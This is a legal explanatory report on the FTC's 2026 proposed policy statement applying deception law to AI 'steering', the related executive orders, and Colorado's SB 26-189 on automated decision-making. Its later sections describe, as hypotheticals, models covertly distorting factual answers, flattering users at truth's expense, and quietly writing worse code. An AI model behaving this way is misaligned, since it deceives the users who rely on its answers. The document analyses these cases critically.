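# The FTC's 2026 proposal on state AI laws and Colorado's SB 26-189

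## The FTC Act, preemption and the executive order of December 2025

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that enforces federal law against deceptive business practices and unfair competition. On 1 July 2026 it released a proposed policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) warned that companies could be deceiving their customers if they distort the output of their AI systems for undisclosed ideological ends. It said a Colorado statute, which the state had just replaced with a narrower one called SB 26-189, appears to push companies into doing this. The agency argued that the federal scheme overrides such laws where they conflict with it.

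That argument combines consumer deception law with preemption, the constitutional doctrine under which federal law displaces state law. The President had ordered the FTC to make the argument.

The FTC is designed to have five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. Only two commissioners voted on the AI proposal, both in favour.

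### Section 5 and the test for deception

The FTC's general power over consumer matters comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (FTC 2016). Unfairness and deception are separate charges, and the AI proposal relies only on deception. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that filed comments on the proposal, explains that to prove unfairness the agency must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs.

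The modern test for deception comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter the FTC (1983) wrote in October 1983 to a House committee that had asked how the agency decided what counted as deceptive. The test has three elements. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC judges it from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

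A shop uses bait and switch when it advertises a washing machine at a very low price, with no intention of selling it, to attract customers and sell them a more expensive model. The advert is deceptive because it implies a genuine offer that does not exist, a reasonable shopper would believe it, and the price is her reason for making the trip. The FTC does not need to find a customer who was actually deceived, because the test is whether the advert is likely to mislead.

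The FTC illustrated one limit of the test with a passage about Danish pastry from a 1963 decision. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio who sells it under that name does not legally deceive them, because they are an unrepresentative few. However, a claim can have several reasonable meanings, and the seller is responsible for any that is false. If a company aims its product at a particular group, such as children or doctors, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim.

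Omissions can also be deceptive, and the AI proposal relies most on this part of the test. A company commits a misleading omission when it leaves out information that would have kept a claim, or a consumer's reasonable expectation, from being misleading. Under the 1983 letter, some omissions are lawful even though disclosure would have helped consumers. The agency can sometimes presume that an omission creates a false belief, but in other cases it may need evidence of what consumers expected, which is difficult for a product as new and variable as a chatbot.

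A disclosure does not always cure the problem either. The FTC looks at the overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so fine print may fail to correct a misleading headline.

Materiality is usually the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it generally presumes the same of information about a product's purpose, safety, efficacy or cost. Where no presumption applies, it can rely on a consumer survey, testimony, or evidence that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature.

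### What a policy statement can do

A statute is a law that Congress has passed. A rule, or regulation, is law that an agency makes using power Congress has given it, and it binds the companies it covers. A court ruling decides what the law means in a particular dispute and may bind other courts. A policy statement has less legal force than any of these. An agency uses it to announce how it interprets the law and plans to enforce it. A company does not break the law by disregarding a policy statement. To win a case against that company, the FTC would still have to prove a violation of Section 5 itself.

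The Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a notice and gives no effective date. The law firm BCLP (2026) says a policy statement is normally "the least binding form of guidance from an agency" and finds it curious that the FTC sought public comment on this one.

Still, a nonbinding statement can remain influential for decades. The FTC issued the 1983 letter over the dissent of two commissioners and attached it to its decision in *Cliffdale Associates* the following year. More than forty years later, in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects any enforcement under the AI proposal to follow the same three-part test. The letter has probably lasted largely because the FTC drew its principles from decades of decided cases,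 so a court that followed the letter was mostly following precedent.

Preemption is harder to establish by policy statement. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), in a comment joined by about twenty other attorneys general, argues that the FTC has no authority to declare a state law preempted, whereas Congress can do so by amending the statute and courts can do so by interpreting it. ICLE is far more sympathetic to the FTC's wish for a uniform national policy, but it also expects judges to give the statement little deference. The statement probably does carry little legal weight, since commenters with such different politics agree on this.

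An executive order, which is the President's written instruction to the executive branch, also can't preempt state law by itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the December 2025 order has no preemptive force of its own because it is neither a statute nor a regulation issued under one. Someone has to raise preemption in court, such as a company defending itself against a state's enforcement action or the federal government suing the state. The firm advises that companies have to obey the state law until a court strikes it down.

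### The kinds of preemption

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts the cases by how Congress shows its intent to override state law.

In express preemption, the plainest form, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. The cigarette-labelling law, for example, bars states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of cigarettes whose packets carry the federal labels. The Massachusetts Attorney General contrasts that law with Section 5, which has no such clause. The FTC concedes this, so it has to argue for implied preemption, where a court infers from the structure and purpose of a federal law that it displaces state law.

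Under field preemption, a court may infer that Congress meant to regulate a whole subject alone, which bars even state laws that would help the federal scheme. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 1941 to a Pennsylvania law that required foreign nationals to register with the state when federal law already required them to register with the national government.

Otherwise, a state law is preempted only if it conflicts with the federal one, which can happen in two ways. Impossibility preemption arises when no one can obey both laws. The Supreme Court's example, which Adkins and colleagues repeat, is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on selling avocados with less than 8%, which would leave growers with no avocados they could lawfully sell.

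Obstacle preemption applies when it is possible to obey both the state and federal laws, but obeying the state law would defeat the federal law's purpose. In a case from 2000, people sued Honda under state law for selling a car without a driver's airbag. Honda could have fitted one without breaking any federal rule. But federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among restraint systems, and the lawsuits would have taken that choice away, so the Court held that federal law preempted the lawsuits.

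All of these depend on what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has sometimes, though inconsistently, started from the presumption that Congress did not mean to override state law in areas that states have traditionally regulated.

Writers use "conflict preemption" to mean different things. Adkins and colleagues follow the standard usage, which covers both impossibility and obstacle preemption. ICLE uses the broad meaning in the body of its comments, but in the introduction it uses the term for impossibility alone and treats obstacle preemption as separate. Arnold & Porter likewise distinguishes a law that "actually" conflicts from one that poses an obstacle. Ropes & Gray explains conflict preemption by the obstacle test only. So a sentence such as "there is no conflict between the Colorado law and Section 5" may mean only that a company can comply with both, without addressing whether the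 Colorado law poses an obstacle to federal law.

### The two executive orders

The FTC's proposal takes its contrast between accuracy and ideology from an order about government purchasing. President Trump signed that order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (EO 14319), on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies not to buy language models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Models that agencies buy must be "truthful" when users ask for facts, and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

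In the purchasing order, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and he justified the new conditions on the ground that the government was the buyer. The order also allows a developer to build in an ideological judgment if the user asked for it or can readily see it. The vendor can show this by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's question. The FTC's proposal does apply to the private market, but disclosure similarly helps companies comply, since a company that clearly tells its customers what its system is designed to do does not deceive them.

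The White House issued EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. Congress had already declined twice to stop the states from regulating AI, as Ropes & Gray recounts. The Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill, and a similar proposal for the annual defence bill also failed. In the order, Trump asked Congress for a national standard and called for action against the most "onerous" state laws until one existed.

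He objected to a patchwork of fifty regimes, which he thought especially hard on start-ups, and to state laws that reach beyond state borders. He also objected to states making companies build ideological bias into their models, and singled out Colorado, whose original AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205) banned "algorithmic discrimination". He wrote that this ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order cites no provision of the act that would have this effect and gives no example of a false result. Ropes & Gray's summary omits the "may" and describes the Colorado law as "forc[ing]" models to produce such results.

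Most of the order concerns other tools. The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs. States with laws on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce their AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states. The White House released a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, according to Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today* (2026).

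Section 7 of the executive order gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to AI models, in consultation with the President's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The statement had to explain when Section 5 displaces state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", which presupposes that it sometimes does. The White House did not define "truthful outputs". The phrase fits a chatbot's answer about the date of a battle much better than a score predicting a job applicant's performance.

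The heading of section 7 goes further and describes the target as state laws "Mandating Deceptive Conduct in AI Models". Under the 1983 test, altering an output is not the same as deceiving a consumer. If a developer changed its model's answers to satisfy a state and prominently told every customer, it would be hard to say who had been misled. Arnold & Porter expects the states to argue similarly that anti-discrimination safeguards can coexist with truthful disclosure. To connect altered outputs to deception, the FTC would need a state law that required developers to conceal the change as well as make it, or an argument that the law made concealment likely enough to obstruct Section 5.

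The 90-day deadline passed on 11 March 2026 without a statement from the FTC. Colorado had rewritten its law by the time the FTC released its proposal on 1 July.

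## What Colorado's SB 26-189 requires

SB 26-189 replaced Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, before that law took effect. The earlier law would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan.

### Why Colorado replaced its first law

SB 24-205 centred on a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The duty applied to developers, the companies that make AI systems, and to deployers, the companies that use them to make decisions about people. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) describes the developer's duty as one of "reasonable care", which required developers to make a reasonable effort but not to guarantee results.

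The law also required deployers to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The assessment had to cover, among other things, the system's intended uses, its foreseeable risks of discrimination and the deployer's plans for monitoring it. Developers had to give deployers documentation of the same risks. Companies also had to report known or foreseeable risks of discrimination to the state attorney general, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

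Industry criticised the law, and an attempt to amend it stalled in the regular 2025 session. Governor Jared Polis called a special session that August, but amendments stalled again and legislators agreed only to delay the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a work group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

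Before that replacement reached the legislature, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the old law. In its complaint of 9 April 2026, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), the company accused Colorado of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". It said the law would force its chatbot, Grok, to promote the state's ideology instead of pursuing the truth. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI claimed that the law compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection.

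The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with its own complaint. It argued that SB 24-205 violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. The department's reasoning seems to be that a company trying to even out its results between groups would have to treat individuals differently.

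No court ruled on these claims. xAI and the state jointly asked for a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge stayed enforcement. Arnold & Porter attribute the stay to the likelihood that a new law would soon replace the old one. HR Dive (2026) reports that the order gave xAI 28 days from the adoption of new legislation or implementing rules to amend its complaint or ask for an injunction. That period ended in the second week of June. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026) listed the case as ongoing on 1 June, but the complaint challenged a statute that Colorado has since repealed, and xAI would need a different complaint to challenge SB 26-189.

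According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

### Which systems and decisions the law covers

The law's scope depends on several definitions, each building on the one before. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), first defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. ADMT doesn't have to involve machine learning, so a fixed formula that gives job applicants points for each year of experience could qualify. In this respect the law is broader than SB 24-205, which covered only systems that infer from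 their inputs how to generate outputs.

Most of the law's duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which is ADMT that a company uses to "materially influence" a "consequential decision". A consequential decision concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial and lending services
- insurance
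- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

SB 24-205 also covered legal services. SB 26-189 can also cover decisions about price or terms, if these are bad enough to substantially limit someone's access.

An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the statute) and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A landlord who uses software to rank applicants for an apartment, and considers only the top five, is using covered ADMT. Software that only books the viewings is not covered, because the law exempts routine scheduling.

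Colorado's threshold for covering a system is lower than California's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's law may cover a tool that ranks job candidates even if a recruiter makes every final choice. It does not exempt small companies or nonprofits.

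SB 26-189 exempts many technologies, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a person to review. Its definition of a consequential decision also excludes advertising, search, content moderation, cybersecurity and fraud prevention.

SB 26-189 also exempts most ordinary chatbots, which matters for the FTC's argument. Technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language is not ADMT if it has an acceptable use policy that prohibits using it in consequential decisions and nobody contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for that use. A chatbot like Grok would fall outside the law when someone asks it about history or politics, provided its maker had met both conditions. Colorado regulates chatbots mainly through a companion statute, HB 26-1263. According to the Colorado Attorney General's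 *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, that statute covers matters such as estimating users' ages, telling them they are talking to an AI and responding to signs of self-harm.

Some industries get special treatment, and law firms' summaries differ on whether the new law is easier on them. Holland & Knight (2026) emphasise new accommodations for health-care organisations, insurers and creditors. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that the legislature removed earlier conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities. The law's text supports both points. Lenders remain covered, but they need not send a second notice if the one they already send under federal credit law contains everything Colorado requires. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination count as complying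 in their insurance business, but not in hiring.

Health-care providers and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt outside employment. But the exemption lists only sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706, not section 6-1-1707, on discrimination lawsuits. A hospital that is exempt from most of the notice requirements may therefore still face a claim under section 6-1-1707.

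### What developers and deployers have to do

A developer must give each deployer a description of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data it was trained on (as far as the developer knows them), and its known limitations and risks. The developer must also provide instructions for using the system, monitoring it, and having humans review it, and the information the deployer needs to write its own notices. If the developer changes the system in a way likely to affect its outputs, it must tell deployers within a reasonable time. It must keep records, including version numbers and changelogs, for at least three years.

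These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for consequential decisions. None of them requires the developer to test for bias or to change an output. They could make it harder for a developer to change its scoring secretly, because it would have to notify deployers of any change likely to affect performance in the intended use. The documentation can leave out trade secrets, though, so a deployer might learn that the scoring had changed but not exactly how.

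The deployer deals with the public. Before it uses covered ADMT in a consequential decision, it must give clear and conspicuous notice that it is doing so. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside the online application form, is enough.

The deployer has additional duties to someone who gets an adverse outcome, which means a denial, a substantial reduction or markedly worse terms. Within 30 days, it must send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and provide a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

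Suppose a warehouse company rejects an applicant after its screening tool scores her 41 out of 100. She asks for her data and finds that the tool recorded two years of experience when she has five. She can have her years of experience corrected, but she can't demand that the company correct the score, because the right of correction excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

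She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to overturn it, must look at the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. He also needs enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind the score. If he decides to hire her, that changes the company's decision without changing the tool's output of 41.

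That distinction matters to the dispute with the FTC, which is about changes to a model's outputs. SB 26-189's notice, correction and review provisions lead to disclosure, more accurate inputs or a different human decision.

The table compares the two Colorado laws, drawing on the analysis by Arnold & Porter and the enacted text of SB 26-189.

| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in it | Any technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
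| Discrimination | A separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing state discrimination laws apply |
| Deployers' risk work | Risk policy, impact assessment and, in some cases, annual reviews | None |
| Developers' documents | Include foreseeable discrimination risks and a summary of data governance | Intended uses, training data categories, known limitations and risks, instructions |
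| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system, nature of the decision, right to opt out of profiling | That the deployer uses covered ADMT, and how to learn more |
| Enforcement of these duties | State attorney general only | State attorney general only |
| Start date | 30 June 2026, after a delay | 1 January 2027 |

### Section 6-1-1707 and discrimination lawsuits

The FTC objects mainly to the liability provisions in section 6-1-1707, which it thinks put pressure on developers to alter their models' outputs.

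Under subsection 1, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in a lawsuit alleging unlawful discrimination under state law if covered ADMT materially influenced the decision. The subsection names the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act but also covers other state anti-discrimination laws.

It isn't clear how much subsection 1 adds to existing law. An employer that discriminates is already liable, whatever software it used. A software vendor's position is different because it doesn't hire or reject anyone. Subsection 1 might only confirm that existing laws still apply when a company uses software, or it might make vendors liable where those laws would have reached only the employer, landlord or lender. Arnold & Porter describes it both ways, first as providing that existing laws apply to these uses and later as imposing liability on developers or deployers. The legislature created no new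 private right of action, which supports the narrower reading. But the detailed rules on sharing fault would have little purpose if developers could rarely be defendants. The FTC's concern about pressure on developers is more plausible under the broader reading.

Under subsections 2 to 4, a court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how far each was responsible. If the damages were $100,000 and the developer was 30% at fault, it would ordinarily owe $30,000. The section doesn't create joint and several liability, which would let the victim collect the whole sum from either company, but it leaves that rule in place where existing law allows it. It also doesn't assign any liability to the victim unless existing law already does.

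Subsection 5 protects developers from liability for their customers' misuse of a product. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for, and the product materially influenced the unlawful decision. If a vendor sells a tool for planning shifts and an employer uses it to choose whom to dismiss, the vendor isn't liable under this section. Under subsection 6, the employer remains liable for its own acts, including such misuse if the developer had supplied the required documents.

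Subsection 7 restricts indemnity clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover another's legal costs or damages. Developers and deployers can't use these clauses to pass on liability for their own violations of Colorado discrimination law, and any clause that does so is void. The restriction doesn't apply to a developer that met its documentation duties if the deployer used its product for something the developer never intended. Companies may still buy insurance.

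This is probably the part of the section that changes a developer's incentives most. Without it, a large vendor could require every customer to bear the cost of discrimination claims. Now the vendor has to insure itself, restrict what it sells the product for, or try to keep the product from discriminating. Only the last of these might involve changing the outputs, and a vendor could also prevent discrimination by fixing bad data or removing an irrelevant factor, which may make the tool more accurate.

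Under subsections 8 and 9, a company can't defend itself against another legal claim by showing that it sent all the notices SB 26-189 requires, and it can't excuse discrimination by saying that a machine was involved. Connecticut has a similar rule on the second defence, but it also lets courts treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor, according to Arnold & Porter. Colorado's section has no such provision. It also doesn't require a developer to alter a score or to keep an alteration secret.

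### Whether unintended discrimination counts

How much pressure developers face depends on what Colorado counts as unlawful discrimination. Some discrimination laws prohibit only intentional unequal treatment. Others also prohibit disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a tool that favours applicants living near the warehouse might reject more members of one ethnic group because fewer of them live nearby. The vendor has little to fear from that result if the law requires intent, but if the law covers disparate impact, the vendor has a reason to check for such disparities and perhaps adjust the tool.

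SB 26-189 has no equivalent of the old law's "differential treatment or impact" language, which was objected to in the executive order. The legislature referred to "unlawful discrimination" under other state laws without defining it, so the text neither establishes nor rules out disparate-impact liability in any of the seven domains. Texas, by contrast, softened its AI law by requiring intent for a discrimination claim.

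The answer therefore has to come from the discrimination law that governs each kind of decision and how courts have interpreted it. It may differ for a job, a mortgage and a university place. Insurance has its own statute on unfair discrimination by algorithms and predictive models, so a rule for employers would not automatically apply to insurers.

Anyone who argues that SB 26-189 penalises developers for unequal results would need to identify a Colorado law that already prohibits those results without proof of intent, and show that a developer can be sued under it. The argument could hold in some domains but not others. Where it holds, the deployer would have faced the same liability before SB 26-189, and only the developer's share would be new.

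### Enforcement

Only the state attorney general can enforce the duties to provide documents and notices, keep records and honour consumers' rights, so a rejected applicant can't sue over a late notice. She can still sue for discrimination where she already had that right, because the legislature expressly preserved existing remedies.

A violation of SB 26-189 counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. That act sets the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the company notice and 60 days to fix it before suing. This requirement does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires on 1 January 2030.

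SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The legislature doesn't seem to have expected a large enforcement campaign in the first months. It gave the department of law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The attorney general's rules

Attorney General Phil Weiser has until the same date to adopt rules on adverse-outcome notices and consumer rights. He may also clarify what "materially influence" means. His office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and an interim revision on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October.

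In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to several parts of the revision. According to Crenshaw, the state would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A recruiter who saw the score of 41 and rejected the applicant would trigger the presumption even if she had reached her view independently.

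Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, and he has a point, because the statute requires that the output affect the outcome. But the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. The employer can also find out what the recruiter looked at much more easily than the applicant can.

The interim draft would also require deployers to name their data sources and to show people their final scores on request. The Chamber wants deployers to identify only categories of data, and warns that people could use disclosed scores to infer how a company's model works. Companies would find it harder to secretly adjust scores they have to reveal, though an applicant couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had been adjusted.

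At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Weiser's office kept the January start date in the interim draft. But in a cover letter that Crenshaw quotes, it promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that the promise doesn't bind the office.

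On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the date companies must comply. The Colorado General Assembly listed no action on the bill after Polis signed it, and no report of final rules had appeared by early December.

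## The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

The FTC released its proposed statement on 1 July 2026, sixteen weeks after the deadline in the President's order. The statement applies the 1983 deception test to "steering", the agency's term for designing an AI system to pursue an objective that users did not set and would not expect.

### How the FTC issued the proposal

The day before the deadline, TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, asked the FTC's two commissioners to take public comment before issuing anything. In its letter, *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), the group counted only thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website, none of which seemed to have ended in a ruling on the merits. The agency therefore had almost no decided AI cases to draw on, unlike when it wrote its 1983 letter on deception.

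TechFreedom also reminded the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that in 2024 he had dissented from a policy statement on franchise contracts and criticised agencies that announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". The group added that courts take guidance more seriously after a public consultation. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court deferred to the FTC's interpretations partly because the agency had taken comments when it didn't have to. This advantage has probably shrunk. Sayyed (2026), a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer defer to the agency's interpretation of Section 5.

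After the commissioners' 2–0 vote, the FTC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 FR 41638) and took comments until 31 July. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) quoted Ferguson as wanting to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", a phrase that presupposes such subversion happens. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other civil rights organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

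At the end of August 2026, the FTC's entry in the Federal Register still described the document as a proposed policy statement. Some websites differ. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026), for instance, reports that the FTC issued the statement on 11 March 2026, but that date was only the deadline for issuing it.

### The deception theory

The FTC begins its argument with the claim that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Sayyed treats this sentence as the core of the proposal. The promise is about what a company is trying to do, so a company could keep it even if its chatbot were often wrong.

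According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC thinks consumers have learned to trust AI systems on matters such as education, health, money and personal relationships. The agency infers that consumers expect a system to put accuracy first unless its maker tells them otherwise.

A company defeats this expectation if it steers the system towards something else without disclosing it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many people have died in accidents at nuclear power stations, and the developer, which opposes nuclear power, has trained the model to give inflated figures. The user can't tell from the answer that the developer's politics shaped it.

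Under the 1983 test, the FTC could treat this as a false implied claim, because the company led her to think it was aiming for accuracy, or as a misleading omission, because the company left out the one fact that would have corrected her belief. The company's reasons would make no difference. According to Steptoe, the FTC has in mind developers that promote their own policy views, respond to public pressure over politically sensitive outputs, or alter outputs under pressure from a state law such as Colorado's. Sayyed, who rejects much of the proposal, agrees that a good motive is no defence to deception.

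The steering must also be material. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC thinks it usually is, because people could spend money on something that falls short of its advertising and could trust answers that the company has deliberately made worse.

Sayyed thinks the FTC could often prove this but shouldn't presume it for a whole industry. The agency promised in the 1983 letter to take "special caution" over materiality for some implied claims, and he thinks caution is especially needed when the distortion affects only a few contested topics. Someone who uses the chatbot only for recipes may not care what it gets wrong about nuclear power. But the FTC has a fairly good reply. It already presumes that information about a product's efficacy is material, and accuracy is close to the whole point of a product people buy to answer questions.

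### The "historical injustices" example

The FTC's most specific example is a developer that secretly trains a model to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". The developer wants to correct what it regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. In the passage, which Arnold & Porter quotes, the FTC says only that a company "could be tempted" to do this.

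The agency took the idea from a Fox News story that it cites in a footnote, *Anthropic’s moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices*. The story describes a 2023 paper by Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, and several other researchers. They observed that larger models can "over-correct" for stereotypes as they receive more training on human input. They wrote that this "may be desirable in certain contexts", such as decisions that try to correct for historical injustices against marginalised groups.

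This is weak support for the FTC's example. The passage is about decisions, and someone can favour correcting a past injustice when awarding scholarships without wanting a chatbot to misstate history. The researchers also published their view. The passage doesn't show that Anthropic trained a product to over-correct, let alone that it hid this from customers.

Sayyed complains that the FTC's main evidence of secret distortion is this one second-hand account, although the agency requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims. He suggests that it gather evidence first, either through a formal rulemaking or under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file reports. In September 2025, the FTC was using this power to seek reports from seven chatbot companies in an inquiry focused on child safety, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to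 rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A similar order about training objectives could show whether secret distortion occurs.

### What the FTC does not count as steering

A hallucination is a false output that a model produces because of its technical limits. If the chatbot inflated the number of nuclear deaths because it confused two accidents, the FTC would not call that steering. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports the agency's view that such errors "generally" do not raise the same concerns. A company that advertised a false error rate could still get into trouble, but for an ordinary false claim about performance.

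Sayyed calls the distinction sensible and wants the FTC to expand it. It may be harder to apply than it looks, because training can produce errors that nobody chose. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that score well. If the raters prefer agreement to correction, the model may learn to flatter users at the expense of the truth. This is probably not steering, since the developer was trying to make the answers better. But if the developer discovers the problem and leaves it alone because flattered users keep their subscriptions, it would be pursuing an objective that users neither set nor expected, and the FTC would have a much stronger case.

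The FTC also accepts that AI systems have several legitimate objectives. Spencer Fane lists brevity, clarity, relevance and accuracy among them, and notes that users can ask for inaccurate output, such as fiction. A short answer that leaves out an exception is less accurate than one that includes it, but it would satisfy most people who ask a quick question.

So the FTC has to say which undisclosed objectives users would accept and which they wouldn't. It admits in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw". Its example of a clear violation is "forcing an AI system to prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else" (quoted in *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026). Few developers would design a general-purpose chatbot like that. A dispute is more likely over a system that is accurate on nearly everything but slanted on a few subjects, and the footnote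 offers little guidance on that case.

The proposed statement also exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, and limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed thinks these exemptions may be good policy but finds no basis for them in the law of deception. He argues that a safety refusal also keeps users from getting what they wanted, so the FTC should require disclosure of both practices or neither, unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other.

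He is right that the FTC needs a reason, but there is a fairly obvious one for refusals. A user who gets a refusal knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere, while the user with the inflated death toll thinks she has one. This reason wouldn't cover every cybersecurity limit. If a developer made its model quietly write worse code whenever a request looked suspicious, an innocent programmer would be as unaware of the problem as the user who asked about nuclear power.

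### What a company would have to disclose

The FTC doesn't forbid steering itself. A company can change what consumers expect by clearly and conspicuously telling them that its system is "designed to produce outputs that prioritize certain objectives" over what they ask for.

PPC Land reports that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not satisfy the FTC, and that a notice shown once and afterward found only in the fine print probably wouldn't either. The FTC says disclaimers must be "similarly persistent and prominent" to the impression they correct. The further a system departs from what people expect, the more visible the notice has to be. Sayyed considers this part of the proposal faithful to the 1983 letter.

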